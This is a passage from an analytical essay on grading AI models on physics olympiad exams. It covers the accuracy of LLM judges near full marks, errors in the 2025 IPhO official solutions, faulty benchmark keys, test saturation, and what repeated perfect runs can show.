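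A solution with full marks has no partial credit to interpret, so none of this affects it. But a score of 29 is ambiguous, because the point could have been lost for a few untidy lines or for describing a machine that runs backwards.

### Mistakes that stay in the conversation

The 2022 rules do not allow error carried forward for results that are clearly wrong, such as those with the "wrong sign of the effect", on the grounds that the contestant has had another opportunity to notice that something must have gone wrong.

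A model that receives the sub-problems one at a time can't use this opportunity fully. If it gets the direction wrong in C.2 and corrects it from C.3 onward, it still loses the point for C.2. If it doesn't correct the error, it may lose many more points, so Huang expects scores to vary considerably from run to run.

One might therefore expect models to do better when they receive a whole problem at once, since they can then revise before they finish. They can also see the later questions, which sometimes contain hints about the earlier ones. But in the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, one sub-problem at a time won all 16 pairings of a model with a contest, including these four on the IPhO paper:

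| Model | Whole IPhO problem at once | One sub-problem at a time | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.84 | 25.67 | 2.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.19 | 27.30 | 3.11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.80 | 25.63 | 4.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.90 | 22.73 | 2.83 |

If the arrangement made no difference, the chance of 16 wins out of 16 would be one in 65,536. The comparisons are not fully independent, because they reuse the same four models and four contests, but the direction of the effect is hardly in doubt. Its size varies widely. On the International Chemistry Olympiad, which is marked out of 60, Claude Opus 4.7 gained 10.53 points and GPT-5.5 gained only 0.46.

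Zhao and colleagues think the model benefits from concentrating on one question at a time. This benefit seems to outweigh the disadvantage of being unable to go back. But working this way doesn't help a model that misunderstands the situation from the start, as GPT-5 did with the clock, because its later answers build on the same misunderstanding.

The average gain on the IPhO paper is 3.4 points, far more than the few tenths of a point at stake in D.4 or a skipped line. It comes from how the exam is given, so no marking rule can correct it. Contestants receive the whole paper at the start. Neither way of giving the exam to a model reproduces their situation exactly, since a model that writes one long solution can't put it aside and return to it an hour later.

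Zhao and colleagues also limit the credit for work that follows from a mistake. The model's earlier answer must contain a definite result, such as a formula or a number, so that the grader can check later work against it. If a model never gives a valid answer, a note of the failure stays in the conversation, but there is no result to carry forward. Students face much the same rule in practice, because a marker can't check later work against a blank answer.

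Huang's agent never needed credit for work that followed from an earlier mistake, because the merged answers that entered the conversation were all correct. But Huang reports no run in which the agent received a whole problem at once, so it earned its 30 points on problems given in parts, the arrangement that favoured the models in all 16 comparisons.

### What a strict marker would take off 30 points

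The choices that graders made had the following effects:

| Choice | Effect on a model's score | Does it matter at full marks? |
|---|---|---|
| Forgiving small gaps in the working | Raises it, typically by 0.1 or 0.2 per missing line | Yes |
| Ignoring the limits in D.4 | Raises it by up to 0.2 | Yes |
| Accepting descriptions of drawings | Raises it by up to 0.5 in C.5, and more in the clock problem | Yes |
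| Taking the higher of the answer and step scores | Raises it or leaves it unchanged | Yes, but Huang did not do this |
| Giving nothing for fluent work on a wrong physical picture | Lowers it | No |
| Giving one sub-problem at a time | Raised it by 2.8 to 4.8 on the 2025 paper | Yes, because it makes full marks more likely |

A very strict marker who insisted on real drawings and every line of the scheme would take 0.5 points from the agent in C.5, leaving 29.5. A run that also omitted both limits in D.4 would score 29.3. That run would lose more points for the two drawings in the clock problem, and a loss of over 0.1 there would put it below Tong's 29.2.

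Such a marker would be unreasonable to insist on a drawn map in C.5, where a good description shows the same understanding. The case for ignoring the limits in D.4 is also strong. But the agent's lead over the best student is only 0.8 points, so even the claim that it beat every contestant depends partly on these marking decisions.

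## How accurate are graders and official solutions near full marks?

Tong Pengyu scored 29.2 out of 30 on the 2025 theory paper, 0.8 points short of full marks. A grader whose totals are usually right to within a point can easily tell a model with 15 points from one with 24, but can't tell whether a model with 29 or 30 did better than Tong. Comparing scores this close also requires official solutions that are right to within a few tenths of a point, and the 2025 solutions had larger errors than that.

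### Why totals can agree when marks don't

The table compares the marks that a human expert gave two models on the 2024 IPhO paper with the marks for steps from Yu and colleagues' LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Part | Gemini 2.5 Pro: expert | Judge | Difference | Claude 4 Sonnet: expert | Judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 2.7 | 2.8 | +0.1 |
| 1B | 4.4 | 6.0 | +1.6 | 3.7 | 3.8 | +0.1 |
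| 2A | 5.2 | 4.7 | −0.5 | 4.5 | 3.7 | −0.8 |
| 2B | 4.3 | 3.8 | −0.5 | 3.4 | 2.8 | −0.6 |
| 3A | 4.1 | 4.3 | +0.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 3B | 3.8 | 2.8 | −1.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | +0.8 |
| Total | 24.8 | 24.6 | −0.2 | 18.7 | 18.3 | −0.4 |

The totals are close because the judge was too generous on some parts and too strict on others, so its errors mostly cancelled out. The absolute errors add up to 3.8 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.4 for Claude 4 Sonnet.

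Yu and colleagues take these results as evidence that their judge marks much as a human does, while Huang cites the same table as evidence that it doesn't. The judge's two totals were close to the expert's, but its marks for the parts were not. Two solutions and one expert are too few to show how often the totals would agree this well. Agreement also depends on which model is the judge, since OpenAI's older GPT-4o gave totals for steps that were 5.9 and 4.4 points too low.

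Zhao and colleagues have much more data. Their two medallists marked five models' answers to the 40 sub-problems of the 2025 paper, giving 200 marks to compare with a judge's. The correlation between the medallists' marks and the judge's was about 0.83 for both of the Google models that served as judges, where 1 would mean that the two sets of marks rose and fell exactly together. On average, Gemini 3.1 Pro's mark for a sub-problem differed from the medallists' by 0.066 points, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's by 0.069.

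Those differences are small, but 40 of them add up to more than 2.6 points per paper. Every total was still within a point of the medallists', so well over half of the disagreement must have cancelled. Zhao and colleagues reasonably argue that the high correlation shows the totals don't agree through cancellation alone, but cancellation still accounts for much of the agreement.

Grading errors can't cancel out in the same way near full marks. Suppose a solution deserves every point on the exam. The judge can't give it more than the maximum on any sub-problem, so every mistake lowers the total. A judge that wrongly withheld a point on one sub-problem in fifty would give this solution a perfect score less than half the time. If a solution instead has a single subtle flaw and the judge overlooks it, the solution gets full marks, again with no opposite error to correct the total.

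LLM judges can overlook flaws. Zhao and colleagues had four of them grade 50 chemistry answers about molecular structure, and the judges gave at least half a point too much on 5, 8, 9 and 21 answers respectively. These rates may not apply to the IPhO, because physics answers are probably easier to check than descriptions of molecules.

The 200 marks give no evidence of how accurate the judge's totals are when nearly every answer is right, because the best of the five models scored only 24.1 points. They give some evidence of how it grades correct work, since some individual answers earned full marks. The researchers also adjusted the judge on these same answers. They reached the agreement only after supplying the experts' reasons, requiring a separate score for each line and adding rules for known difficult cases. The judge's errors would probably be somewhat larger on answers not used in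 the adjustment.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 29.45 on the 2025 paper, 0.25 points above Tong, so the judge's error could easily be larger than the model's lead.

### Six judges and one set of answers

Zhao and colleagues also took one set of Gemini 3.5 Flash's answers to the 2026 IPhO paper and had six models mark it three times each. The answers never changed, so all the variation in the scores comes from the marking.

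| Judge | How it received the problem's figures | Mean out of 30 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Images | 29.75 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Images | 29.08 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Images | 28.75 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Images | 28.25 | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Text descriptions | 28.08 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Text descriptions | 27.75 | 1.0 |

The judges' means range from 27.75 to 29.75. Among the four judges that saw the images, the range is still 1.5 points, nearly twice the difference between Tong's score and a perfect score.

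The same judge can also give different marks when it grades the same work again. Claude Opus 4.7's figures, for example, fit two total marks of 29.75 and one of 27.75. Across the physics and chemistry papers, the judges gave the same mark all three times on between 90% and 97% of questions. The 2026 IPhO paper has 23 questions worth 1.3 points each on average, so a judge that is consistent on 95% of them still changes its mark on about one, which can move the total by a point.

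Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the highest marks to the physics answers, which it had written itself. The chemistry results don't suggest that it favours its own work, because it also wrote those answers and gave them 56.0 out of 60, the lowest mean of the four judges with images. It may be more lenient when marking physics, or it may be right about the physics answers and the other judges too strict. The test measures how much the judges disagree, but without human marks it can't show which of them is correct.

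Gemini 3.5 Flash was also the judge for the study's main results on the 2026 paper, where six models scored 29.75. The test suggests that a different judge might have given some of them 28 or 29. Oddly, the six models came from five companies, yet all lost exactly a quarter of a point. They may all have made the same mistake, the judge may have wrongly refused all six the same credit, or the marking scheme may be faulty there. One would have to read the answers to find out.

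Huang marked all of the agent's solutions by hand, having concluded that LLM marks correlate with human ones but that accurate results need human grading. Hand marking avoids the disagreement among the judges, but a human marker still needs a correct solution to mark against.

### Three errors in the 2025 paper

Before running the agent, Huang had Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview look for mistakes in the problems and official solutions, then checked its findings. There were three errors, two in *Hydrogen and galaxies* and one in the champagne problem.

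The first is in the rotation curve for B.2. The problem treats the galaxy as spherical, so the speed v of an object orbiting at distance r gives the mass closer to the centre than r, M(r) = v²r/G. A larger orbit encloses everything that a smaller one does. Mass can't be negative, so M(r) can stay the same or grow as r increases, but it can't shrink. For any two distances r₁ < r₂, therefore,

v₁²r₁ ≤ v₂²r₂, or v₂ ≥ v₁√(r₁/r₂).

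In a spherical galaxy, orbital speed can fall with distance no faster than 1/√r. It falls at exactly that rate when there is no mass outside the bulge, as the planets' speeds do around the Sun. Physicists call such a curve Keplerian, and IPhO describes the red curve as Keplerian outside the bulge. But the printed curve falls faster than 1/√r.

The official solution uses a speed of 20 kilometres per second, read from the curve at 10 kiloparsecs. At a quarter of that distance, a Keplerian curve would show twice the speed, 40 kilometres per second, and a contestant would get the same mass from either point. If the printed curve showed 50 there, the mass within 2.5 kiloparsecs would be (50/40)² ≈ 1.56 times the official answer, and the region between 2.5 and 10 kiloparsecs would need a negative mass to bring the total back down. A contestant who read this point correctly and used the right formula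 would be 56% above the official mass, outside the 25% tolerance, and would lose 0.1 points for the number. A strict marker might take off another 0.1 for the reading.

Huang left the curve as it was and changed the marking. The solver may use any point beyond the peak, and the mass must be within 25% of the value an exact reading of that point gives.

In the study by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5 lost 0.2 points in B.2 for using the wrong point on the curve. Under the corrected scheme, its answer would earn full marks if that point was beyond the peak and GPT-5 read it accurately. If the point was inside the bulge, the deduction was right.

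The second error concerns the direction in which three sources of radio waves are moving. Waves from a source that is moving away arrive at a lower frequency (a redshift), and waves from an approaching source arrive at a higher one (a blueshift). One figure shows a source closer to the centre of the galaxy than the Sun is. According to the official solution, such a source moves away from the Sun at a speed of

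v = v☉(R☉/R − 1) sin 30°,

where v☉ is the Sun's orbital speed, and R☉ and R are the distances of the Sun and the source from the centre. If R is smaller than R☉, v is positive and there should be a redshift. But all three peaks in the printed spectrum are at higher frequencies than the original, which is a blueshift.

A contestant who applies the physics correctly to the printed spectrum therefore gets a negative v and an R larger than R☉. The official distances are 0.95, 0.78 and 0.67 times the Sun's, but with a negative v the same three peaks give about 1.06, 1.4 and 2.0, which puts the sources outside the Sun's orbit instead of inside it. To get the official answers, a contestant has to ignore the sign or get it wrong.

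The careful contestant could lose most of the points for speeds and distances in C.4, and then up to 0.4 points in C.5 for drawing the circles and marking the sources on them. A sensible marker who noticed the contradiction would give credit for work that follows from it. Huang fixed the problem by relabelling the horizontal axis of the spectrum and adding a minus sign to the marking scheme's formula for speed. Another researcher, Lin Yang, independently confirmed the error.

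The third error is a slip in the algebra for B.3 of the champagne problem, where contestants find the thickness h of the film that bursts at the top of a bubble. The solution combines three formulas:

h = 2σ/(ρv²), v = r/t and r = (2/√3) a²√(ρg/σ).

Here σ is the surface tension, ρ the density of the liquid, v the speed at which the film pulls back, r the radius of the film, t the time it takes to burst, a the radius of the bubble and g the acceleration due to gravity. Substituting the second and third formulas into the first gives

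h = 3σ²t² / (2a⁴ρ²g).

The official solution has

h = (3t²/2a⁴) √(σ³/(ρ³g)).

The printed version can't be right because its units are wrong. The first formula for h, the thickness of the film, gives a length, but in the second all the units cancel. Under the markers' rule about wrong dimensions, a contestant who wrote the official formula should get no points for it.

The official value for the thickness is correct because the examiners calculated it from the right formula. A contestant with the right algebra would match the official value but not the official formula, and an attentive human marker would probably work out why. It's less clear what an LLM judge would do. Zhao and colleagues instruct theirs to award points exactly according to the marking scheme, so it might deny points to a correct solution because its formula differs from the scheme's.

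Huang found no public mention of any of these errors, including in earlier evaluations of AI systems on the paper. The mistake that Brian Zhang noticed during the exam may or may not have been one of these three.

### Correcting the paper after the students have taken it

Huang made all the corrections before running the agent, so Huang could not have chosen them to rescue particular solutions. They also make the exam a better test of physics, because a solver should not lose points for using the right formula.

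But they make the comparison with students less fair. The contestants worked from the contradictory spectrum, and some may have spent several minutes wondering whether they had the sign wrong. The agent received a spectrum that agreed with the other figure. Unlike the agent, a student could also lose 0.1 or 0.2 points in B.2 by choosing a place on the curve where the printed speeds were too high, unless a team leader spotted the problem at moderation.

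A fair comparison would require re-marking the best students' scripts with the corrected scheme. Tong lost 0.8 points on the whole paper, but we don't know where. If 0.2 of those were lost in B.2 on a point near the peak, the corrected score would be 29.4. Re-marking still wouldn't make up for time lost to a contradictory figure. The corrections are therefore better suited to judging whether the agent's physics was right (a criterion-referenced reading of its score) than to ranking it against students (a norm-referenced reading), which depends on everyone taking the same test.

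How Huang found the errors could also favour the agent slightly, because the agent runs on the same model that reviewed the paper. A model is most likely to report an error where its own answer differs from the official one. If the model and the official solution make the same mistake, the model is unlikely to report it, so the mistake stays in the scheme and earns points. Huang's checks reduce this risk for the errors the model reported, but not for any it missed.

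### How often are other answer keys wrong?

Some tests written for AI models have a much higher error rate than three in 40 sub-problems. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists, most of them at Yale, check six such tests. They used only questions without images that have a definite final answer, so there was no partial credit to dispute.

For four of the tests, the reviewers looked at 250 questions on which the original grader had rejected every answer from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. They found that the question or its official answer was faulty in 143 cases, the grader had rejected a correct answer in 95, and the model had made a mistake in only 12 (4.8%). With the two other tests, which the reviewers checked differently, the model was at fault in 19 of 308 cases (6.2%).

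Some errors in grading and official solutions are very simple. On one test, a program that compared the written form of each answer with the official one gave zero to P/(3√6) because the official answer was √6P/18, which is the same quantity. Another question asked for the ratio of two non-negative quantities, and its official answer was −√2. The correct answer was 2 − √2, but the official solution dropped the 2 in the last line of arithmetic.

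Scores rose on all six tests after the corrections. These are GPT-5.6-Sol's on the three tests that experts wrote specially for AI models:

| Test | Questions before | Score before | Questions after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 47.3% | 116 | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 61.0% | 49 | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 | 32.3% | 54 | 87.5% |

HLE-Physics consists of the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many academic subjects. The increase there needs the most care because the reviewers removed 86 faulty questions instead of repairing them. The model's score rose from 47.3% on 202 questions, or about 96 correct answers, to 78.7% on 116 questions, or about 91. The percentage rose without an increase in correct answers because the model had failed most of the removed questions.

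Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that the sets differ, but point out that the model often correctly solved questions whose official answers were wrong, so the removed questions are not simply ones it couldn't do. That must be true of many of them. If the reviewers had been able to repair all 86, the model's score on the full set could have ranged from 45% (if it failed every repaired question) to 88% (if it solved them all).

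On these four tests, the reviewers also checked only the answers that the original graders had rejected. The graders had accepted 252 others, and any wrong answer among them that matched a wrong key would still count as correct.

The CMT-Benchmark result is more convincing. Its questions cover the theory of solids and other condensed matter. The reviewers repaired 29 of them and removed only one, so the two scores cover nearly the same test. On CritPt, a set of research-level problems, the reviewers had no access to the official answers, so they worked out their own. The model scored 82.6% on 56 of these problems before the reviewers changed any questions. Most of the increase on CritPt must therefore come from the different answers and grading and from leaving out 14 problems, rather than from clearer questions.

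The IPhO paper is much more reliable than HLE-Physics, where at least 43% of the questions had a fault. Delegation leaders from more than 80 countries examine an IPhO paper before the students see it, and argue about the marks afterwards. But even a few faults matter more as models improve, because near full marks they can account for most of the points a model loses. If the key is wrong on 2% of a test, a model that makes mistakes on 40% of the questions loses only about one in twenty of its lost points because of the key. For a model that makes mistakes on 1%, the share is two thirds.

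### Two meanings of "perfect"

Matching every line of the official scheme as printed would be a strange standard for a perfect score on the 2025 paper, because a solver would have to treat a blueshift as a redshift and give the thickness of a film as a number without a unit. A model that did this would most likely have seen the official solution. Huang marked B.3 against the corrected formula and gave the agent full marks in all five runs, so the agent did not reproduce the official mistake. This is further evidence against word-for-word memorisation, but not against contamination in general.

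"Perfect" can also mean that a competent physicist using a corrected marking scheme finds no reason to deduct marks. This better meaning applies to the agent's 30 points, but it makes the score depend on the physicist's judgment. In the study by Ansari and colleagues, two reviewers separately examined 196 of the rejected answers and disagreed about 56. Most of those disagreements were about whether the question or the grader was at fault. In 22 cases (11% of the 196), the reviewers disagreed about whether the model had made a mistake, and a third reviewer had to decide.

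A grader had already rejected all of those answers, so experts should disagree much less often about ordinary IPhO solutions. But the agent's five runs contain 200 answers, and Huang reports no second marker. If another physicist objected to one answer in a hundred, the two disputed answers could leave only three of the five perfect scores.

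## Can a perfect score be told apart from a saturated test?

Even if Huang marked all 200 answers correctly and the agent did earn 30 out of 30 five times, those scores can't show whether it was slightly or vastly too good for the exam, because it would get 30 points either way. Evidence of that has to come from elsewhere, such as the scores of similar systems on harder exams or the errors in the raw solutions that the agent merged.

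### Saturated for whom?

The 2025 theory paper was not saturated for the students who sat it. Tong Pengyu had the best score, 29.2, and the 37th-best was 20.8. Huang's agent got the maximum every time on the same three problems, which were unchanged apart from Huang's corrections. The paper separated the students because each of them found some of it hard, so it can't separate systems that solve all of it without difficulty.

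A few perfect scores don't make a test saturated. At the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, seven of the 666 contestants had full marks, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* (July 2026). The exam couldn't rank those seven against one another, but they form only 21 of the 221,445 pairs of contestants. AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (July 2026) that Huawei and Xiaohongshu had announced that their AI systems scored 100% on the same exam. If only the seven students and the two systems had taken it, the exam couldn't have ranked any of them, because all nine would have tied.

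Saturation also depends on which AI models take a test. Zhao and colleagues gave the 2026 IPhO theory exam to fourteen models. Six tied at 29.75 points, and the other eight had eight different scores between 20.75 and 28.00. The exam can still rank those eight, but for the top six it meets both of Akhtar and colleagues' conditions for saturation, because the six scores are indistinguishable and close to the highest that any model has reached.

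It is harder to say how well the 2026 paper separated students, because their marks aren't public. The Indian education site Careers360 cites the organising committee as saying that a few Indian students came close to full marks in both the theory and practical exams. If many of the best students came that close, they may have been hard to tell apart too.

### How much one perfect score can tell us

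The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a simple model of test-taking in 1960. It gives each test-taker an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, b, on the same scale. The chance that the test-taker answers the question correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(b − θ)).

Someone whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance rises to 73% when ability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% at two units and 98% at four.

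The model also gives a measure of how much a question helps examiners estimate someone's ability. This measure, called the question's information, is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a right answer. It is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half, and shrinks towards zero as a right answer becomes certain. For the same reason, a line of a marking scheme separates the most pairs of contestants when half of the contestants earn its points.

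A test's information is the sum of the information from each question. The standard error is one divided by the square root of that sum, and is roughly how far an estimate of ability is likely to be from the truth.

The International Physics Olympiad's *Theoretical Exam-Solution* (2026) covers 23 sub-problems. A simplified version of the paper would have 23 questions, each marked right or wrong and each with difficulty b = 0.

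| Ability θ | Chance of answering a question correctly | Average score out of 23 | Test information | Standard error | Chance of full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 11.5 | 5.75 | 0.42 | 1 in 8.4 million |
| 2 | 0.88 | 20.3 | 2.41 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 22.6 | 0.41 | 1.57 | 0.66 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 22.9 | 0.06 | 4.2 | 0.94 |

For a middling test-taker (θ = 0), the standard error is 0.42, so examiners could usually tell them from someone two units away. At θ = 6, the standard error is 4.2, which is more than the distance between the middling test-taker and someone who gets 98% of the questions right.

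A system at θ = 4 gets about one question in 56 wrong and a system at θ = 6 about one in 404, so the weaker system would make about seven times as many mistakes in a long piece of work. But both would usually get full marks on this paper, with probabilities of 0.66 and 0.94. If a system is equally likely to be either one before the test, a perfect score raises the probability that it is the stronger one from 50% to only 59%, because the stronger system is only 0.94/0.66 ≈ 1.4 times as likely to get a perfect score.

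A perfect score is much better evidence against low ability. A system at θ = 2 would get full marks only about 5% of the time, so full marks suggest an ability of roughly 2 or more. They set no upper limit, because in this model a perfect score becomes more likely the higher the ability is. (The formula for the standard error is an approximation that works badly when nearly every answer is right, so the 4.2 is only a rough figure.)

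Harder questions would separate the two systems easily. If all 23 had a difficulty (b) of 5, the system at θ = 4 would average 6.2 correct answers and the one at θ = 6 would average 16.8. Even with only two questions at b = 4 and the other 21 at b = 0, the chances of full marks would be 0.17 and 0.74, so a perfect score would be more than four times as likely from the stronger system. How well a perfect score distinguishes between systems therefore depends heavily on the hardest few questions in the test.

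### Where the simplified paper differs from a real one

The abilities of 4 and 6 are illustrations, not estimates for any real system, and several of the model's assumptions don't hold for a real exam.

In the model, each answer is a separate chance to go wrong, but IPhO sub-problems build on one another. In the 2026 problem about magnetic cooling, contestants find a formula for the heat a magnetic material exchanges at constant temperature, and they need it again for two later sub-problems. The first problem on that paper is an exception because it has three unrelated questions, about a gate in a dam, an electron orbiting with a positron, and an ozone molecule.

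If the links were so tight that a system got either every part of a problem right or every part wrong, the paper would in effect have three questions instead of 23. The chances of full marks would then be 0.95 at θ = 4 and 0.99 at θ = 6, so a perfect score would barely help us tell the two systems apart. The real paper is between these extremes, so the calculation with 23 separate questions probably overstates how much we can learn from a perfect score.

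On the simplified paper, the question about the dam gate would count for as much as one asking for the magnetic field inside a ring, although the real paper gives 3 points for the gate and 0.2 for the field. Real examiners also give partial credit, which helps them see how badly a solution went wrong and makes a score of 27 more informative than a count of wrong answers. Partial credit can't add any information when a system has earned the marks for every line.

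The assumption that ability is one number is the hardest to defend for AI models. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, GLM-5.1 beat GPT-5.5 by 28.40 points to 21.50 on the 2025 Asian olympiad but lost by 8.20 to 19.00 on the European one. If ability were one number, the abler model should have done better on both, and gaps this large are hard to put down to chance. A perfect score on one exam may therefore predict a model's performance on the next even less well than the Rasch model suggests.

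### Six models with 29.75 points

The scores of the six tied models on other papers are the best evidence that the 2026 IPhO paper had stopped measuring differences between them. The table gives their results on that paper, the USA Physics Olympiad (USAPhO), the Nordic-Baltic Physics Olympiad (NBPhO) and the European Physics Olympiad (EuPhO), all from Zhao and colleagues:

| Model | IPhO 2026, out of 30 | USAPhO 2026, out of 150 | NBPhO 2026, out of 72 | EuPhO 2025, out of 30 |
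|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29.75 | 150.00 | 59.20 | 19.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 29.75 | 148.25 | 51.40 | 13.30 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.75 | 148.50 | 49.30 | 16.80 |
| GLM-5.1 | 29.75 | 150.00 | 48.60 | 8.20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.75 | 146.00 | 48.30 | 22.50 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 29.75 | 148.00 | 46.80 | 15.60 |

The NBPhO is the cleanest comparison, because the researchers used the same procedure for all three 2026 physics papers. The six scores there still range from 46.8 to 59.2 points, or 65% to 82% of the maximum.

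However, most of that range is GPT-5.5's lead over the other five models, which are within 4.6 points of one another. Some of those smaller differences may be chance. Zhao and colleagues estimated how much the models' averages over four 2026 contests (these three and the International Chemistry Olympiad) depend on which problems were in the papers. GPT-5.5 averaged 93.3% of full marks, with a 95% interval from 91.0% to 95.9%, and Qwen3.7-Max averaged 85.2%, with an interval from 79.8% to 90.5%. Those intervals don't overlap, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's, from 83.8% to 93.2%, overlaps with both. The intervals also don't allow for variation between runs or errors by the judge, so there is good evidence that GPT-5.5 is better than Qwen3.7-Max on papers like these, but much less evidence for the order of the models in between.

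The EuPhO scores range more widely, from 8.2 to 22.5 out of 30. For that exam, the researchers gave every model text descriptions instead of images and used an earlier version of the judging system, so the scores can't show exactly how much harder the European paper was than the 2026 IPhO paper. But all six models took the European paper under the same conditions, so the procedure alone doesn't explain why one scored almost three times as much as another. The gap between the highest and lowest scores is also far larger than the two points by which LLM judges disagreed about a single set of IPhO answers.

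Gemini 3.1 Pro came first of the six on the European paper and fifth on the Nordic-Baltic one. The six are good at different things, so they have no single true ranking. The IPhO paper is too easy for those differences to lose any of them points.

All six models scored at least 97% on the USAPhO, so it is about as uninformative as the IPhO for this group. Reporting both results adds little evidence of ability, because neither paper has many questions that any of these models is likely to get wrong. Their scores varied more on the theory paper of the 2026 International Chemistry Olympiad. Five of the six scored between 46.68 and 54.91 out of 60, and GPT-5.5 averaged 54.84 in a separate set of repeated runs.

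### The missing quarter point

None of the fourteen models scored 30 on the 2026 IPhO paper, and the best six all scored 29.75. If those six lost the quarter point because they left out some physics, a better system could still score higher. If the judge refused the quarter point to every model, 29.75 was the highest score that any of them could have earned.

The six tied models probably lost 0.25 points for the same reason. GPT-5.5 scored 29.75 each time it answered the whole paper afresh, so its loss wasn't a random slip. Three of the six models were given the original figures and three were given only descriptions, so a misread figure is an unlikely explanation. Three of the 23 sub-problems are worth only 0.2 points each, so if the loss was a single deduction, it must have come from one of the other twenty.

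The best candidate is a question about ozone, worth 2.5 points. A photon splits an ozone molecule into an oxygen molecule and an oxygen atom. Contestants have to find the lowest light frequency at which the oxygen molecule can fly off at an angle θ to the light's direction.

The photon's momentum sets the centre of mass moving forwards at a speed V. Relative to the centre of mass, the oxygen molecule can fly off in any direction, at a speed u that depends on how much energy is left after the bond breaks. Its possible velocities therefore lie on a circle of radius u, centred a distance V ahead of the origin.

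For an angle of less than 90°, the molecule can only just leave in the required direction when the circle touches the line drawn from the starting point at that angle, so

u = V sin θ.

For an angle greater than 90°, the line points backwards, so its nearest point to the centre of the circle is its starting point. For any such angle, u must therefore exceed V, and the lowest frequency is the same as at 90°.

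A solver who uses only algebra gets u = V sin θ for every angle, which is wrong for backward angles. At 150° it gives half the necessary speed. At 180° it gives u = 0, so the molecule would move forwards with the centre of mass instead of backwards.

According to the International Physics Olympiad's solution, this case is "essentially impossible to see in a brute force algebraic solution" and needs "a small amount of points". A quarter point would fit that. Six models that all solved the problem by algebra could easily have left out the backward angles, and a judge following the marking scheme would then have deducted the same amount from each.

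The official solutions don't confirm that this case is worth 0.25 points, though, because they give only the total for each sub-problem. The comment seems to apply to the solution that uses the circle, while the official algebraic solution ends with the general formula and never mentions backward angles, so an examiner might well give it full marks. Zhao and colleagues don't publish the points for individual lines, so the cause of the shared loss is unknown.

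An error in the official solutions could also make every model lose the same points. In a question about rays reflected from a curved mirror, one of the formulas listed as equivalent for the slope of a ray has a misplaced bracket, so it gives a slope of zero in a case where the correct slope is cot 2θ. The main formula above it is right, so a competent judge probably wouldn't deduct points from a correct answer because of this error.

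### What repeated runs add

Running an agent several times shows how much its score depends on luck. An agent with a 55% chance of full marks on each run would get five perfect runs in a row only about 5% of the time, since 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05. Huang's five perfect runs therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the chance of an imperfect run is at most about 45%.

That bound is weak for such a consistent result, and more runs would lower it only slowly. PhyArena, an online leaderboard for physics olympiad papers, runs each model eight times and averages the points on each problem. Eight perfect runs would lower the bound to 31%, and 59 would lower it to 5%.

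We can also count answers instead of runs. The agent gave 200 correct answers in a row, which gives an upper bound of 1.5% on its error rate for a typical answer. This sounds much better than 45% but is equivalent, because an agent that gets 1.5% of its answers wrong has a 45% chance of making at least one mistake in 40 answers.

On the simplified paper with 23 questions, the probability of five perfect scores in a row is 0.12 for the system at θ = 4 and 0.75 for the system at θ = 6. Five perfect runs are about six times as likely from the stronger system, compared with 1.4 times for a single run. Repetition helps because rare mistakes have more chances to appear. But this calculation treats the runs as independent, and every run uses the same questions. A system that had learned the solutions to one paper would get full marks every time, and a hundred perfect runs wouldn't show how it would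 do on a different paper.

Repeated runs can also break a tie. Zhao and colleagues retested GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, two of the six models with 29.75 points, on the 2026 paper several times. The study gives the number of runs as three in one place and five in another. GPT-5.5 always scored 29.75. Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 28.75, with 2 points between its best and worst runs, which would fit scores of 27.75, 28.75 and 29.75. Gemini's 29.75 in the main comparison was therefore better than its typical score.

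Differences in the answers probably account for most of that variation. The judge marked each new set of answers and could have added some variation, but it gave 29.75 all three times it marked one set of Gemini 3.5 Flash's answers. GPT-5.5 seems to be the more reliable of the two on this paper.

### Errors that the final score doesn't show

The sign errors in the clock problem spoiled five of the 20 raw solutions to C.2 and five of the 20 to C.3, but they did not affect the agent's score. With only 20 attempts at each part, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%, assuming the attempts were independent.

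They are still more informative about the model than the five perfect scores. At these error rates, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview working alone would get both sub-problems right about 56% of the time. If it made no other mistakes, it would have five perfect runs in a row about 6% of the time. That is just above the usual 5% threshold, so Huang's five perfect scores would not quite rule out that the agent was no more reliable than the model alone. The reason to think merging helped is that Huang saw it turn wrong raw solutions into right answers.

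In the Rasch model, a question that the solver gets right 75% of the time has an information of 0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 0.19, about ten times that of a question with b = 0 for a system at θ = 4. So C.2 and C.3 could still separate the raw model from a better one, even though the final scores could not, since an agent built on either model could score 30 out of 30. If a newer model solved C.2 correctly in 20 raw solutions out of 20, that would be strong evidence of an improvement, because a model with a 25% error rate would do so only about once in 300 sets of 20.

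The final score is arguably a fair description of how the agent performed on this paper, despite the errors in raw solutions, because a user sees only the merged answer. We judge scientists the same way, by what they publish rather than by the mistakes in their drafts. The score is less reliable for predicting how the agent would do on harder problems, because merging works well only as long as the raw solutions are usually right.

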